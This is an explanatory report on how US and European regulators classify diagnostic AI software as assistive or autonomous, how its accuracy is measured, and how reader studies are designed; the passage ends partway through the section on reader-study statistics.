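# Evidence standards for assistive and autonomous AI in medical diagnosis

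## How diagnostic software is regulated and how its accuracy is measured

Diagnostic software takes data about a patient, such as a mammogram, a photograph of the retina or a recording of the heart's rhythm, and produces information about whether the patient has a disease. Most newer products use machine learning, in which a developer trains a model on past cases with known diagnoses and the model then scores new ones. In assistive use, the software gives information to a clinician, who makes the diagnostic decision. In autonomous use, the software's output serves as the diagnostic decision, and no clinician interprets the case first. Regulators ask for different evidence for the two uses, partly because they expect the clinician in assistive use to catch some of the software's mistakes.

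In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell diagnostic software. It uses a system that Congress set up in 1976, mainly for physical devices.

### When software counts as a medical device

US law defines a medical device by its purpose. Anything from an implant to a computer program can qualify if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.

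Congress narrowed this definition in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the Act excluded software for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that makes recommendations to a health professional, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This last exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images. The FDA therefore has authority over a program that looks for tumours on a CT scan, even if a radiologist checks every result, but may have none over a program that matches a patient's record to a treatment guideline.

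### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, according to its page *Classify Your Medical Device*. Makers of class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, need only follow general controls. These apply to every device and include registering with the FDA, reporting adverse events and running a quality system. Class II devices carry moderate risk and must also meet special controls, which are testing, labelling or monitoring requirements specific to one type of device. Class III covers devices that support life, as well as those that could cause serious harm and for which general and special controls do not give enough assurance. Most AI-enabled devices are in class II.

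A new type of device starts in class III by default, regardless of its risk. A company can then reach the market by one of three routes.

| Route | When a company uses it | What the company must show | AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo classification | The device is new and of low or moderate risk | That general controls, or general and special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 40 (2.5%) |
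| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | Safety and effectiveness, from the device's own clinical evidence | 21 (1.3%) |

In the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, a company compares its product with a predicate, an older device legally on the market. The company argues that the new product has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. De Novo is for products with no predicate. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device type, and the agency's page *De Novo Classification Request* notes that later products can then use the first one as their predicate. Premarket approval is the most demanding route and often involves clinical trials.

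IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports in *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) that the FDA aims to decide a De Novo request within 150 review days and usually decides a 510(k) within 90, not counting time when it is waiting for the company. For AI devices cleared in 2025, the median time from submission to clearance was 142 days.

An autonomous device can be regulated as class II rather than class III. IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a physician reviewing the image, and it came to market in April 2018 as a class II device through the De Novo route (IntuitionLabs, *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, 2026).

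The FDA can also move a whole device type to a lower class. It did so in March 2026 for MelaFind, approved in 2011, and Nevisense, approved in 2017, which help dermatologists decide whether to biopsy a suspicious skin lesion. The agency's final order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), moved both from class III to class II, so future products of the type need only a 510(k). In 2022, most members of the FDA's advisory panel had thought the agency needed more information about how the devices perform in real use. The FDA disagreed but added special controls in response, including surveillance after sale unless evidence from before sale makes it unnecessary. A device's class thus depends partly on how much the FDA trusts the available controls.

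### How many devices there are

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The update of 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries and covers decisions up to 29 June. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,230 of them in radiology, or about three quarters. The FDA authorised 18 of the listed devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Mesko found none that used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

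The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices is a fair guide to which regulatory routes companies take, but a poor count of diagnostic products in use. The agency finds devices for the list mostly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns in its introduction to the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the result is not comprehensive. It also adds devices late. The list had 691 entries in October 2023, but the September 2026 version has 807 with decision dates up to that same day in October 2023. Some entries do not diagnose anything; one recent addition helps clinicians plan procedures from images of blood vessels.

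### How Europe differs

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, the manufacturer of any device above the lowest risk class must hire a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to audit manufacturers and their technical files. No central EU agency clears devices. If the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the Union. Software that informs diagnosis is generally in class IIa, the second of four risk classes, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The manufacturer must compile a clinical evaluation of its own product, though it may use clinical data from an equivalent device. For most software, notified bodies publish no summary of the evidence, so outsiders can learn less about a CE-marked product than about one the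 FDA has cleared.

### Why the evidence depends on the intended use

A device's intended use is the purpose, users and patients the manufacturer markets it for. This determines what evidence the manufacturer needs, so two products with identical code can need quite different studies.

Suppose a model scores mammograms for the likelihood of cancer. One company sells it as an aid that marks suspicious areas and leaves the decision to a radiologist. The relevant question is whether radiologists do better with the marks than without them. A second company sells the same model to clear normal mammograms without a radiologist. Now it matters how many cancers the software itself misses, because nobody will check those images before the woman is told she is healthy. The model's own accuracy does not determine whether it succeeds as an aid, because radiologists might ignore a very accurate model,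 or a mediocre one might happen to find the cancers they overlook.

According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI software says that the more autonomously a device operates, the more emphasis may fall on the model's own performance than on that of the clinician and software together. The skin-cancer panel went further and discussed setting higher accuracy thresholds for devices that work alone than for those that support a clinician. It also wanted separate thresholds for dermatologists, primary care physicians and lay users, because they differ in how well they can judge a doubtful result.

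The FDA's device types also reflect intended use. MelaFind photographs the skin at several wavelengths of light and Nevisense passes a small electrical current through it, but they belong to one device type because physicians use both for the same purpose. Conversely, the same trained network could be used in any of four radiology device types, each with its own regulation, including software for diagnosing lesions and software for moving urgent scans up the queue. A petition of October 2025 had to cover all four when it asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from the 510(k) requirement, as AuntMinnie reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA denied the petition in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *FDA denies exemption request for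 radiology AI devices*.

MelaFind and Nevisense both have fixed algorithms, which do not change as clinicians use them. The FDA said in its reclassification order that a product whose algorithm did change would very likely raise different questions of safety, and so could not count as equivalent to them.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

To measure accuracy, investigators compare the software's results with a reference standard, the best available determination of whether each patient has the disease. For skin cancer, this is usually a pathologist's examination of the removed tissue. But doctors do not normally cut out a mole that looks harmless, so some of the FDA's advisers would accept the consensus of experts instead for certain benign lesions.

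Four measures follow from the comparison:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of positive results that are correct.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of negative results that are correct.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a test is right among people who have the disease and people who don't, respectively. A patient who has her test result wants to know how likely she is to have the disease given that result, which can be worked out from the predictive values. These depend heavily on prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the people who take the test.

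Suppose that 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that 1% of them have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Test negative | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test finds 90 of the 100 sick people, but it also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy people, or 10%. Only 90 of the 1,080 positive results are correct, or about 8%. Of the negative results, 99.9% are correct, although 99% of the people tested were healthy to begin with.

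The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same test's positive predictive value rises from 8% to 69%. This is another reason the intended patients matter so much, since a product that works well for a dermatologist's referrals could overwhelm a screening programme with false alarms.

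The example also shows why plain accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, can mislead. The test above is right 90% of the time, while a program that declared everyone healthy would be right 99% of the time but miss every case.

Rare diseases also make testing expensive. At 1% prevalence, a company must test about 10,000 people to find 100 with the disease, and even then a measured sensitivity of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 94%. Investigators therefore often assemble a test set with a much higher proportion of sick patients than a clinic would see. They can still estimate sensitivity and specificity from such a set, but its raw predictive values do not apply to ordinary practice. The estimates can also be too favourable if the added cases are unusually easy to detect, such as large, obvious tumours.

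### The ROC curve and the area under it

Most diagnostic models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity therefore describe a model at one threshold.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a model's performance at every threshold. It plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. A useless model flags sick and healthy people at equal rates, so its curve is a diagonal line. A good model's curve rises steeply towards the top left corner, where sensitivity is high and false alarms are few.

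The area under the curve (AUC) reduces this to one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three sick patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, and the sick patient has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The AUC is the same whether the threshold is 0.65, which misses one sick patient and raises no false alarms, or 0.35, which finds all three sick patients but raises one false alarm.

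Investigators can also calculate an AUC for clinicians by asking them to rate how suspicious each case looks, which makes the AUC convenient for comparing clinicians with software. But a clinic has to act at some threshold, and the AUC includes many that no clinic would use. Two models with the same AUC can therefore perform very differently at the threshold a clinic uses. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For example, a missed melanoma is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

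None of these measures shows whether patients end up healthier. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for studies of every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Such a search can miss studies that use a different name for a product, and nobody would expect a mortality trial for software that only measures the size of a heart chamber. Even so, for nearly all of these devices the public evidence covers only accuracy or something close to it.

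## What counts as assisting and what counts as acting alone

A use of AI is assistive if a clinician interprets the individual case and makes the diagnostic decision, and autonomous if no clinician does. The same product can be used both ways, making the decision on some patients' scans by itself and passing the rest to a radiologist.

IDx-DR, the retinal software described above, is a clear example of autonomous use. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either recommends a visit to an eye specialist or reports a negative result and recommends another test in a year. The doctor who ordered the test sees the result but doesn't interpret the photographs, and most primary care doctors couldn't do so reliably. If the software misses the disease, nobody has a chance to catch the error before the patient goes home.

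Most uses that are hard to classify involve a clinician. For these, it helps to ask whether a software error can reach the patient without an independent human judgement. A judgement is independent if the clinician examines the patient's own data, can draw a diagnosis from it, and is free to disagree with the software. Signing a result with no means of checking it does not count as an independent judgement.

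### The FDA's types of image software

The FDA sorts software that interprets medical images mainly by its intended use. Such software is traditionally called CAD, short for "computer-aided detection", and there are now several types.

| Type | What the software produces | When the clinician interprets the image |
|---|---|---|
| CADt (triage) | A flag on suspicious cases, with no marks on the image | After the software has prioritised the case |
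| CADe (detection) | Marks on suspicious areas | With the marks available |
| CADx (diagnosis) | A score or category, without marking lesions across the scan | With the score available |
| CADe/x (both) | Marks together with a score or category | With both available |
| CADa (autonomous) | An interpretation of the image | Not at all |

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) coined the last label, which is not an FDA term, in *The clinician-AI interface*, a survey of products on the US market. They read the public summaries of 140 clearances from January 2016 to October 2023, which covered 104 products based on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Triage software made up 59% of the products and CADe 19%. The only application of autonomous interpretation was diabetic eye disease. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices has doubled since then, so these shares are out of date, but they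 show that assistive types dominated the market's first years.

The survey also shows that a product's type depends on more than what its model can do. Breast cancer and bleeding inside the skull each had 14 products. The breast products included all four assistive types, while the bleeding products were all for triage. A triage product may not mark where it found the suspected bleed, even if its model could locate it.

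The explanation a product gives affects how a radiologist can check its output. McNamara and colleagues found that most products didn't explain their results, largely because triage products were common. Among those that did, most showed a location; five described the finding in words, five gave measurements and one showed similar past cases. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked location. If the product flags a scan without explanation, she has to search the whole scan, which is slower but arguably leaves her judgement more independent.

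### The American Medical Association's three categories

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their work. In 2022 it added a taxonomy of AI services, based on what the machine does for the physician:

- **Assistive:** the machine detects clinically relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions.
- **Augmentative:** the machine analyses or quantifies data to produce a clinically meaningful output.
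- **Autonomous:** the machine interprets data and reaches clinically meaningful conclusions by itself, without a physician's concurrent involvement.

A physician must interpret and report the result in both of the first two categories, so the AMA's "assistive" is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. Software that marks a lump on a mammogram is assistive, and software that also scores the lump for cancer is augmentative, but the radiologist makes the decision in both cases.

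The AMA divides autonomous services into three levels, according to what a physician must do to stop the machine. At level I, the machine offers a diagnosis or a plan, and nothing happens until a physician acts on it. At level II, the machine starts the plan but alerts a physician, who can override it. At level III, the machine carries out the plan unless a physician takes the initiative to contest it. "Autonomous" is an odd word for level I, since a physician who must act before anything happens might well reconsider the case first. But she might also accept the machine's output without reconsidering the case, and the service would fall into the same billing category.

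### A continuum and a test of independent review

The FDA's main document on AI-enabled devices, the draft guidance of January 2025, has no such categories. The agency wrote that devices "span a continuum of decision-making roles". In *The Clinician's Veto*, a paper about AI that prescribes drugs, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) quote this passage and argue that the FDA stopped short of addressing fully autonomous systems, because it went on to mention devices that "rely on the human to interpret the AI outputs". That reading seems too strong. The phrase fits the supportive end of a continuum, and in the same draft the FDA suggested putting more emphasis on a model's own performance as autonomy increases. Still, a manufacturer cannot tell from a continuum whether its product counts as assistive or autonomous.

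The draft is also not yet final. On 1 October 2026 the FDA listed completing it among its top priorities for the following twelve months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support separates software that the agency regulates as a device from software that it does not, rather than assistive software from autonomous software. The guidance applies the Cures Act's condition of independent review. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two of the guidance's considerations: whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces or directs it, and whether the professional can review the basis for the advice.

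A program that recommends a blood thinner might qualify for the exclusion because it can list the patient's age, heart rhythm and kidney function alongside the relevant guideline, and a doctor can check each item. A neural network that scores a lung scan does not produce a comparable list, and the exclusion does not cover image analysis in any case.

Software that marks mammograms for a radiologist is a regulated device but is also assistive, so this test does not separate assistive from autonomous use. The idea behind the test still applies well beyond decision support, since a clinician who cannot check an output can't do much to correct it.

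### The FDA's grid of independence and harm

The FDA described a more detailed scheme in its August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI systems can accept open-ended requests and produce varying answers, which makes their intended use harder to define. The agency says the paper is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance.

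The scheme is a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions along it.

| Position | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information without urging an action | A risk score for a future heart attack or stroke |
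| Informational, action-directing | Urges a particular action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised | Takes a clinical action under a health professional's supervision | Assigning a diagnosis that a doctor oversees |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Takes a clinical action without supervision | Prescribing an antibiotic by itself |

The other axis measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software is equally independent in both cases. Software that only provides information can also rank high. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) contrasts two of the FDA's examples, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison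 ivy rash and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain.

The FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as taking an action. A program that tells a doctor there is an 80% chance of pneumonia is informational, but the same program is action-taking if it enters "pneumonia" as the patient's diagnosis. The agency would also look at the substance of an output, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a forceful recommendation would not make it less directive.

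The two axes resemble a standard method of risk analysis, in which engineers estimate the probability and severity of harm separately. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, makes this comparison and matches independence with probability, since less oversight leaves more errors uncorrected. The match is imperfect. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA is considering placing measurements and signal processing higher on the consequences axis because users often cannot verify them. But being unable to verify an output makes harm more likely, not more severe.

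Industry wants human review to count on the consequences axis too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urged the FDA to consider the whole pathway from output to clinical action, including whether anyone reviews the output and how qualified that person is. This is sensible in itself, but supervision already lowers a product's position on the independence axis, so a manufacturer could claim credit twice for the same reviewer.

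The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that neither manufacturers nor FDA reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a product on the grid. It feared that sharp borders would tempt companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained what evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I to III. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

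Few products are available to test the grid on. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics counts UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol underneath, so the two sources may disagree partly about whether generating the conversation is enough to count as regulated use of generative AI.

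### How the schemes sort five hard cases

The CAD types depend on the manufacturer's stated purpose and the form of the output. The AMA's categories depend on the work the machine does. The FDA's grid depends on the substance of the output and also on supervision. None of the three quite describes what happens to a particular patient's scan in a particular hospital.

Five uses illustrate the differences. The placements below are inferences from the definitions, and the grid applies only by analogy to products that don't use generative AI.

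| Use | FDA type or label | AMA category | Nearest position on the FDA's grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage software | CADt | Assistive | Informational |
| Removing normal scans from the reading list | None of the four assistive types | Autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Replacing one of two readers | Often CADe/x, if the maker sells the product as an aid | Arguably autonomous | Action-taking, supervised |
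| Drafting a report that a radiologist signs | No clearance yet for the two products discussed below | Augmentative | Action-taking, supervised |
| DermaSensor, for doctors who are not skin specialists | Adjunctive skin-lesion device | Augmentative | Action-directing |

### Triage software and the scans it does not flag

A radiologist eventually reads every scan that triage software sorts, so a bleed the software misses should still get an independent human diagnosis. But if the software reorders a shared queue, moving one scan forward delays others.

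Suppose that ten scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. The third patient in line has a bleed in the brain, and without software her reading starts after 12 minutes. The software fails to flag her scan but moves four scans from behind hers to the front, so her reading starts after 36 minutes. The software's role in the diagnosis is assistive, but it alone caused the delay, because no clinician decided that she could wait.

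How much a delay matters depends on the disease and the length of the queue. Waiting an extra 24 minutes can harm a stroke patient but hardly matters for a slow-growing tumour. The effect also depends on the product's design, since some products alert a specialist and leave the radiologist's queue unchanged. McNamara and colleagues cite studies in which triage led to faster readings and better outcomes for the scans it prioritised, but those results don't show what happened to patients further back in the queue. The FDA's core evidence for triage software is a test of the software alone, which makes sense when the software sets the reading order without a radiologist's input.

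The radiologist may also be falsely reassured when the software raises no flag. The FDA has written to remind health care providers that triage software for blocked large arteries in the brain is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

### Removing normal scans from the reading list

Some software is meant to report scans without a radiologist. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink, which produces final reports on the chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists.

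A software error can reach the patient here. Suppose the software clears 300 of 1,000 X-rays and radiologists read the other 700. If two of the 300 show an early tumour, those two patients receive normal reports even though no clinician has looked at their images.

LaRocco and colleagues argue that a prescribing system is more like heavily supervised decision support than an autonomous agent if it abstains when its confidence is low, hands those cases to a clinician and exposes its reasoning for audit. The same argument would seem to apply to this kind of product. It is a fair description of the system's average behaviour but a misleading one of the cases the system handles itself, because no clinician reviews any of them before the result goes out. The system's use in those cases is still autonomous, though abstaining can make it safer by limiting it to easier cases.

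A hospital could make this use assistive by changing one setting, so that the software puts the 300 X-rays on a separate list for a radiologist to read at the end of the day instead of sending out the normal reports. Spot checks would help less, because if a radiologist reads a random tenth of the cleared images, any given tumour the software missed still has a 90% chance of going unseen.

### Replacing one of two readers

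In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a discussion resolves any disagreement. Some hospitals and researchers have tried replacing one of the two radiologists with software.

A radiologist still reads every image, so this is not autonomous use under the strict definition, but it is not ordinary assistance either. If the radiologist reads the image before seeing the software's result, the software acts as a second reader whose result counts separately from hers, rather than helping her form a view. The AMA could reasonably call that work autonomous.

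The effect on patients depends on whether the software catches the cancers that the remaining radiologist misses. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the first radiologist misses 20 of them. If a second radiologist finds 10 of those 20, the programme misses 10 cancers. If software replaces the second radiologist and finds only 6, the programme misses 14. In each of the four additional missed cases, a radiologist made an independent judgement and was wrong. If the software instead found 14 of the 20, the programme would miss only 6. Knowing whether a human independently judges every case is therefore not enough to tell whether a change is safe or harmful.

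The software's role also depends on how the programme settles disagreements between the software and the radiologist. If a third reader decides, the software cannot overrule a radiologist who suspects cancer. If the programme calls a woman back only when both recommend it, the software can block the recall, even when the radiologist is right.

### Draft reports that a radiologist signs

Several companies are developing generative software that writes the first draft of a radiology report. Cognita CXR is reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology to receive the FDA's breakthrough device designation (Hall, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, March 2026). Harrison.ai, another radiology software company, announced in November that it had also received the designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*,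 2026).

The FDA gives breakthrough designation to devices that might improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but it does not permit the company to sell the device. Harrison.ai notes that its drafting software is for investigational use only, and that just 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorisation.

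This is formally assistive use, because the radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report. Her judgement is independent if she reads the scan and forms a view before correcting the draft, but her signature doesn't show whether she did. If she instead reads the draft first, glances at the scan to confirm it and signs, she may never notice a finding that the draft omits, and an error can reach the patient with only a nominal human check.

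The companies' early figures don't distinguish between these two ways of working. In a pilot study, Harrison.ai found that a draft cut reporting time by 49%, which is better news if radiologists spent less time dictating than if they spent less time looking at the image. The company also found that drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed; both missed the other 37%. Cognita's parent company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, reported an 18% gain in efficiency and better detection of various findings, based on preliminary internal data. None of these figures measures how often radiologists corrected mistakes in the drafts, which one would need to know to judge the value of the radiologist's signature.

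### A skin-cancer device for doctors who are not skin specialists

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light into a skin lesion and analyses the light that comes back. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 through the De Novo route, under the number DEN230008. It is meant to help physicians who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient to one. They may use it only on lesions they already find suspicious, and only alongside their own examination. The result is either "investigate further" or "monitor".

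DermaSensor is labelled as an adjunct to a doctor's judgement, and the doctor must already find a lesion suspicious before she uses the device. If it wrongly returns "monitor" for a melanoma, she can still catch the error by referring the patient anyway. But if the result reassures her, no dermatologist sees the lesion, and the melanoma may grow for months.

A family doctor using a device that analyzes light scattered from a skin lesion is free to disagree with its result, but she has little basis for doing so. A radiologist can look at the spot that a CADe product marks, but the family doctor cannot inspect a pattern of scattered light and see whether the device has misread it. She has only her own view of the lesion, and she used the device because she was unsure of that view. A dermatologist using MelaFind or Nevisense can't check the measurement either, but has far more training to draw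 on when judging the lesion.

The CAD types and the AMA's categories do not account for who the user is. As Arnold & Porter note, the FDA asked in its discussion paper about functions used by generalists instead of specialists. The user matters because the harm from an error depends on whether the doctor follows the device's advice. A false "monitor" would probably be harmless if the doctor refers every suspicious lesion regardless, but the device would then be pointless. It can spare patients unnecessary referrals only if doctors sometimes follow its advice over their own suspicions, and in those cases a false "monitor" can mean that a patient who needs a referral does not get one.

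## Reader studies: what assistive software must show

A company that sells diagnostic software as an aid usually has to show that clinicians are more accurate with it than without it. The standard way to show this is a reader study, in which clinicians, called readers, interpret the same cases with and without the software. Investigators score every answer against the reference standard and estimate the average gain in accuracy.

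Under US regulations, a special control for the device type "medical image analyzer", which covers much CADe software, requires the manufacturer to submit test results showing that the device improves readers' performance in the intended population. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document first issued in 2012, explains how to run such tests. The guidance isn't binding, so a company can use another method that meets the regulation.

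The guidance formally covers only CADe, and makers of diagnosis or triage software should ask the FDA what it expects. However, Innolitics notes in its introduction to *2022 FDA Guidance* (2022) that the agency also cites the document for other kinds of device. For its *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* (2025) ("SaMD" means software as a medical device), Innolitics later looked at 26 recent clearances and concluded that the FDA usually expects a reader study for CADe and CADx, and almost always for products that combine the two.

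### Field tests, retrospective studies and stress tests

The most realistic design is a field test, in which clinicians use the software on new patients. GI Genius, which marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, went through one before the FDA authorised it in 2021. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* (Yuba and Iwasaki, 2022) reports that investigators randomly assigned 685 patients to colonoscopy with or without the software. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. A field test especially suits this software because the doctor steers the camera, and a recording can't show where she would have steered it with the software running.

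A field test for a rare disease needs so many patients that most companies instead run a retrospective study, in which readers interpret old images of patients whose diagnoses are known. The FDA accepts this as a possible substitute for a field test. It also accepts a stress test, which is a retrospective study with more difficult cases than a clinic normally sees.

### Choosing the cases

Investigators first assemble cases that the developer did not use to build the software. They normally include extra cases of disease, so a set of 240 mammograms might contain 100 cancers instead of the usual one or two.

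The FDA allows companies to add extra cases with disease, and extra cases that are hard for clinicians, to a test set. For instance, a company could add small polyps to a test of polyp-detection software. But the agency advises against choosing cases according to how the software performs on them, because a company could then fill the set with tumours that its product finds. Adding hard cases, known as stress testing, can exaggerate the benefit even when the cases are chosen fairly, because software that helps mostly with difficult cases will have a larger average gain in a set full of them. The FDA still encourages stress tests because they provide information about important subgroups and need fewer cases.

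Reusing a test set can inflate an algorithm's score. If a developer tries ten versions on the same 200 cases and submits the best one, its score will be partly luck, because the developer has in effect tuned the product to those cases. The FDA discourages reuse after any retraining. A company that does reuse cases should draw them at random from a larger, growing collection, limit how often each case appears, log every access, and recruit new readers each time. It should also show its developers only summary results.

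### Choosing the readers and the reference standard

The readers should resemble the people who will use the product. A few colleagues from one clinic may share habits that other clinicians don't have. Readers' experience matters too, since a product might help trainees a lot and specialists hardly at all. Before the study, the readers practise with the software and the rating scale on separate cases.

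The clinicians who establish the reference standard must not also serve as readers. They may base it on biopsies, follow-up scans or their own interpretation of the images. Innolitics found that a consensus of radiologists is typically enough for CADe, where the question is whether an abnormality is visible, but CADx may need a pathology report or a year or more of follow-up to establish whether the lesion was malignant. If a panel of radiologists uses only the original images and misses a faint tumour, the study will count the software's correct mark on it as a false alarm.

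### Reading with and without the software

In the most common design, called a fully crossed, multi-reader, multi-case study, every reader interprets every case both with and without the software. Each reader serves as her own control, so differences in skill between readers don't distort the comparison. Researchers can organise the readings in two main ways, and the choice should depend on how the company intends clinicians to use the product.

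The sequential design suits software that acts as a second reader. The radiologist interprets the scan alone and records her answer. The software's marks then appear, and she can revise her answer. Because the two answers come minutes apart, little else changes between them. However, she also gets a second look at the scan, which might have improved her answer even without the software. A reader who knows that help is coming may also be less thorough the first time, which would inflate the apparent gain. To discourage this, the FDA suggests randomly selecting some cases for unaided reading only, and not telling the reader which ones until she has recorded her first answer.

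The crossover design suits concurrent software, whose marks are available from the start. It has four steps:

1. Investigators randomly divide the cases into groups A and B.
2. In the first session, the reader interprets group A without the software and group B with it.
3. She waits for a washout period of at least four weeks, so that she forgets the images.
4. In the second session, she interprets group A with the software and group B without it.

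If readers are more tired in one session, the fatigue affects both conditions equally and cancels out. But rereading adds random variation, because a radiologist may change her mind about a scan a month later for reasons unrelated to the software.

Testing a product sequentially when it is meant for concurrent use would be misleading, because the radiologist would have to form an opinion before seeing the software's marks, which she would not have to do in the clinic.

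The FDA accepts a comparison with a clinician working alone or, for a second-reader product, with two clinicians reading each case, which is a harder standard to beat. A company may instead compare its product with the predicate to test whether the new software helps as much as the old one.

### Scoring by AUC or by correct location

The FDA recommends including a measure from the ROC curve, such as the AUC, in the main analysis. To produce the curve, readers rate their suspicion of each case, for example from 1 to 100. The agency also wants investigators to calculate sensitivity and specificity from explicit decisions, such as "recall" or "no recall", instead of inferring them from the ratings. A reader can make the decision first and then give a rating consistent with it.

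Investigators need to collect both ratings and decisions because ratings can improve without better decisions. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 reader study, collected both from every reader. The software improved the AUC modestly and shortened reading time, but diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly. If a radiologist who orders a biopsy at a suspicion rating of 50 or higher raises her rating of a cancer from 60 to 75, her AUC may rise, but the patient's care stays the same.

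An ordinary AUC also ignores location. Suppose a patient has a tumour in the left lung, and the reader calls the scan suspicious because of a harmless shadow in the right lung. The reader still gets full credit, although a biopsy of the right lung would miss the tumour. Investigators can avoid this by requiring the reader to mark the suspicious spot. The localisation ROC (LROC) curve counts a case as correct only if the mark is in the right place. The free-response ROC (FROC) curve allows several marks per patient and plots sensitivity against the number of false marks.

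Investigators then have to define the right place. They might require the reader's mark to overlap the true lesion by a certain amount, or the centre of the mark to fall inside the lesion. A generous rule will count some lucky guesses as correct, so the company should fix the rule, the main measure and the criteria for success before the study starts.

### Why both readers and cases are samples

A reader study might test software with 20 radiologists and 200 old scans, but a hospital wants to know whether it will help other radiologists with future patients. The analysis must therefore allow for chance in which radiologists and patients were selected for the study.

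If 20 readers each interpret 200 cases, they produce 4,000 answers in each condition, but those answers are not independent. If the set happens to contain many cancers that the software detects well, all 20 readers will benefit. Likewise, a reader who happens to work unusually well with the software will do so across all 200 cases.

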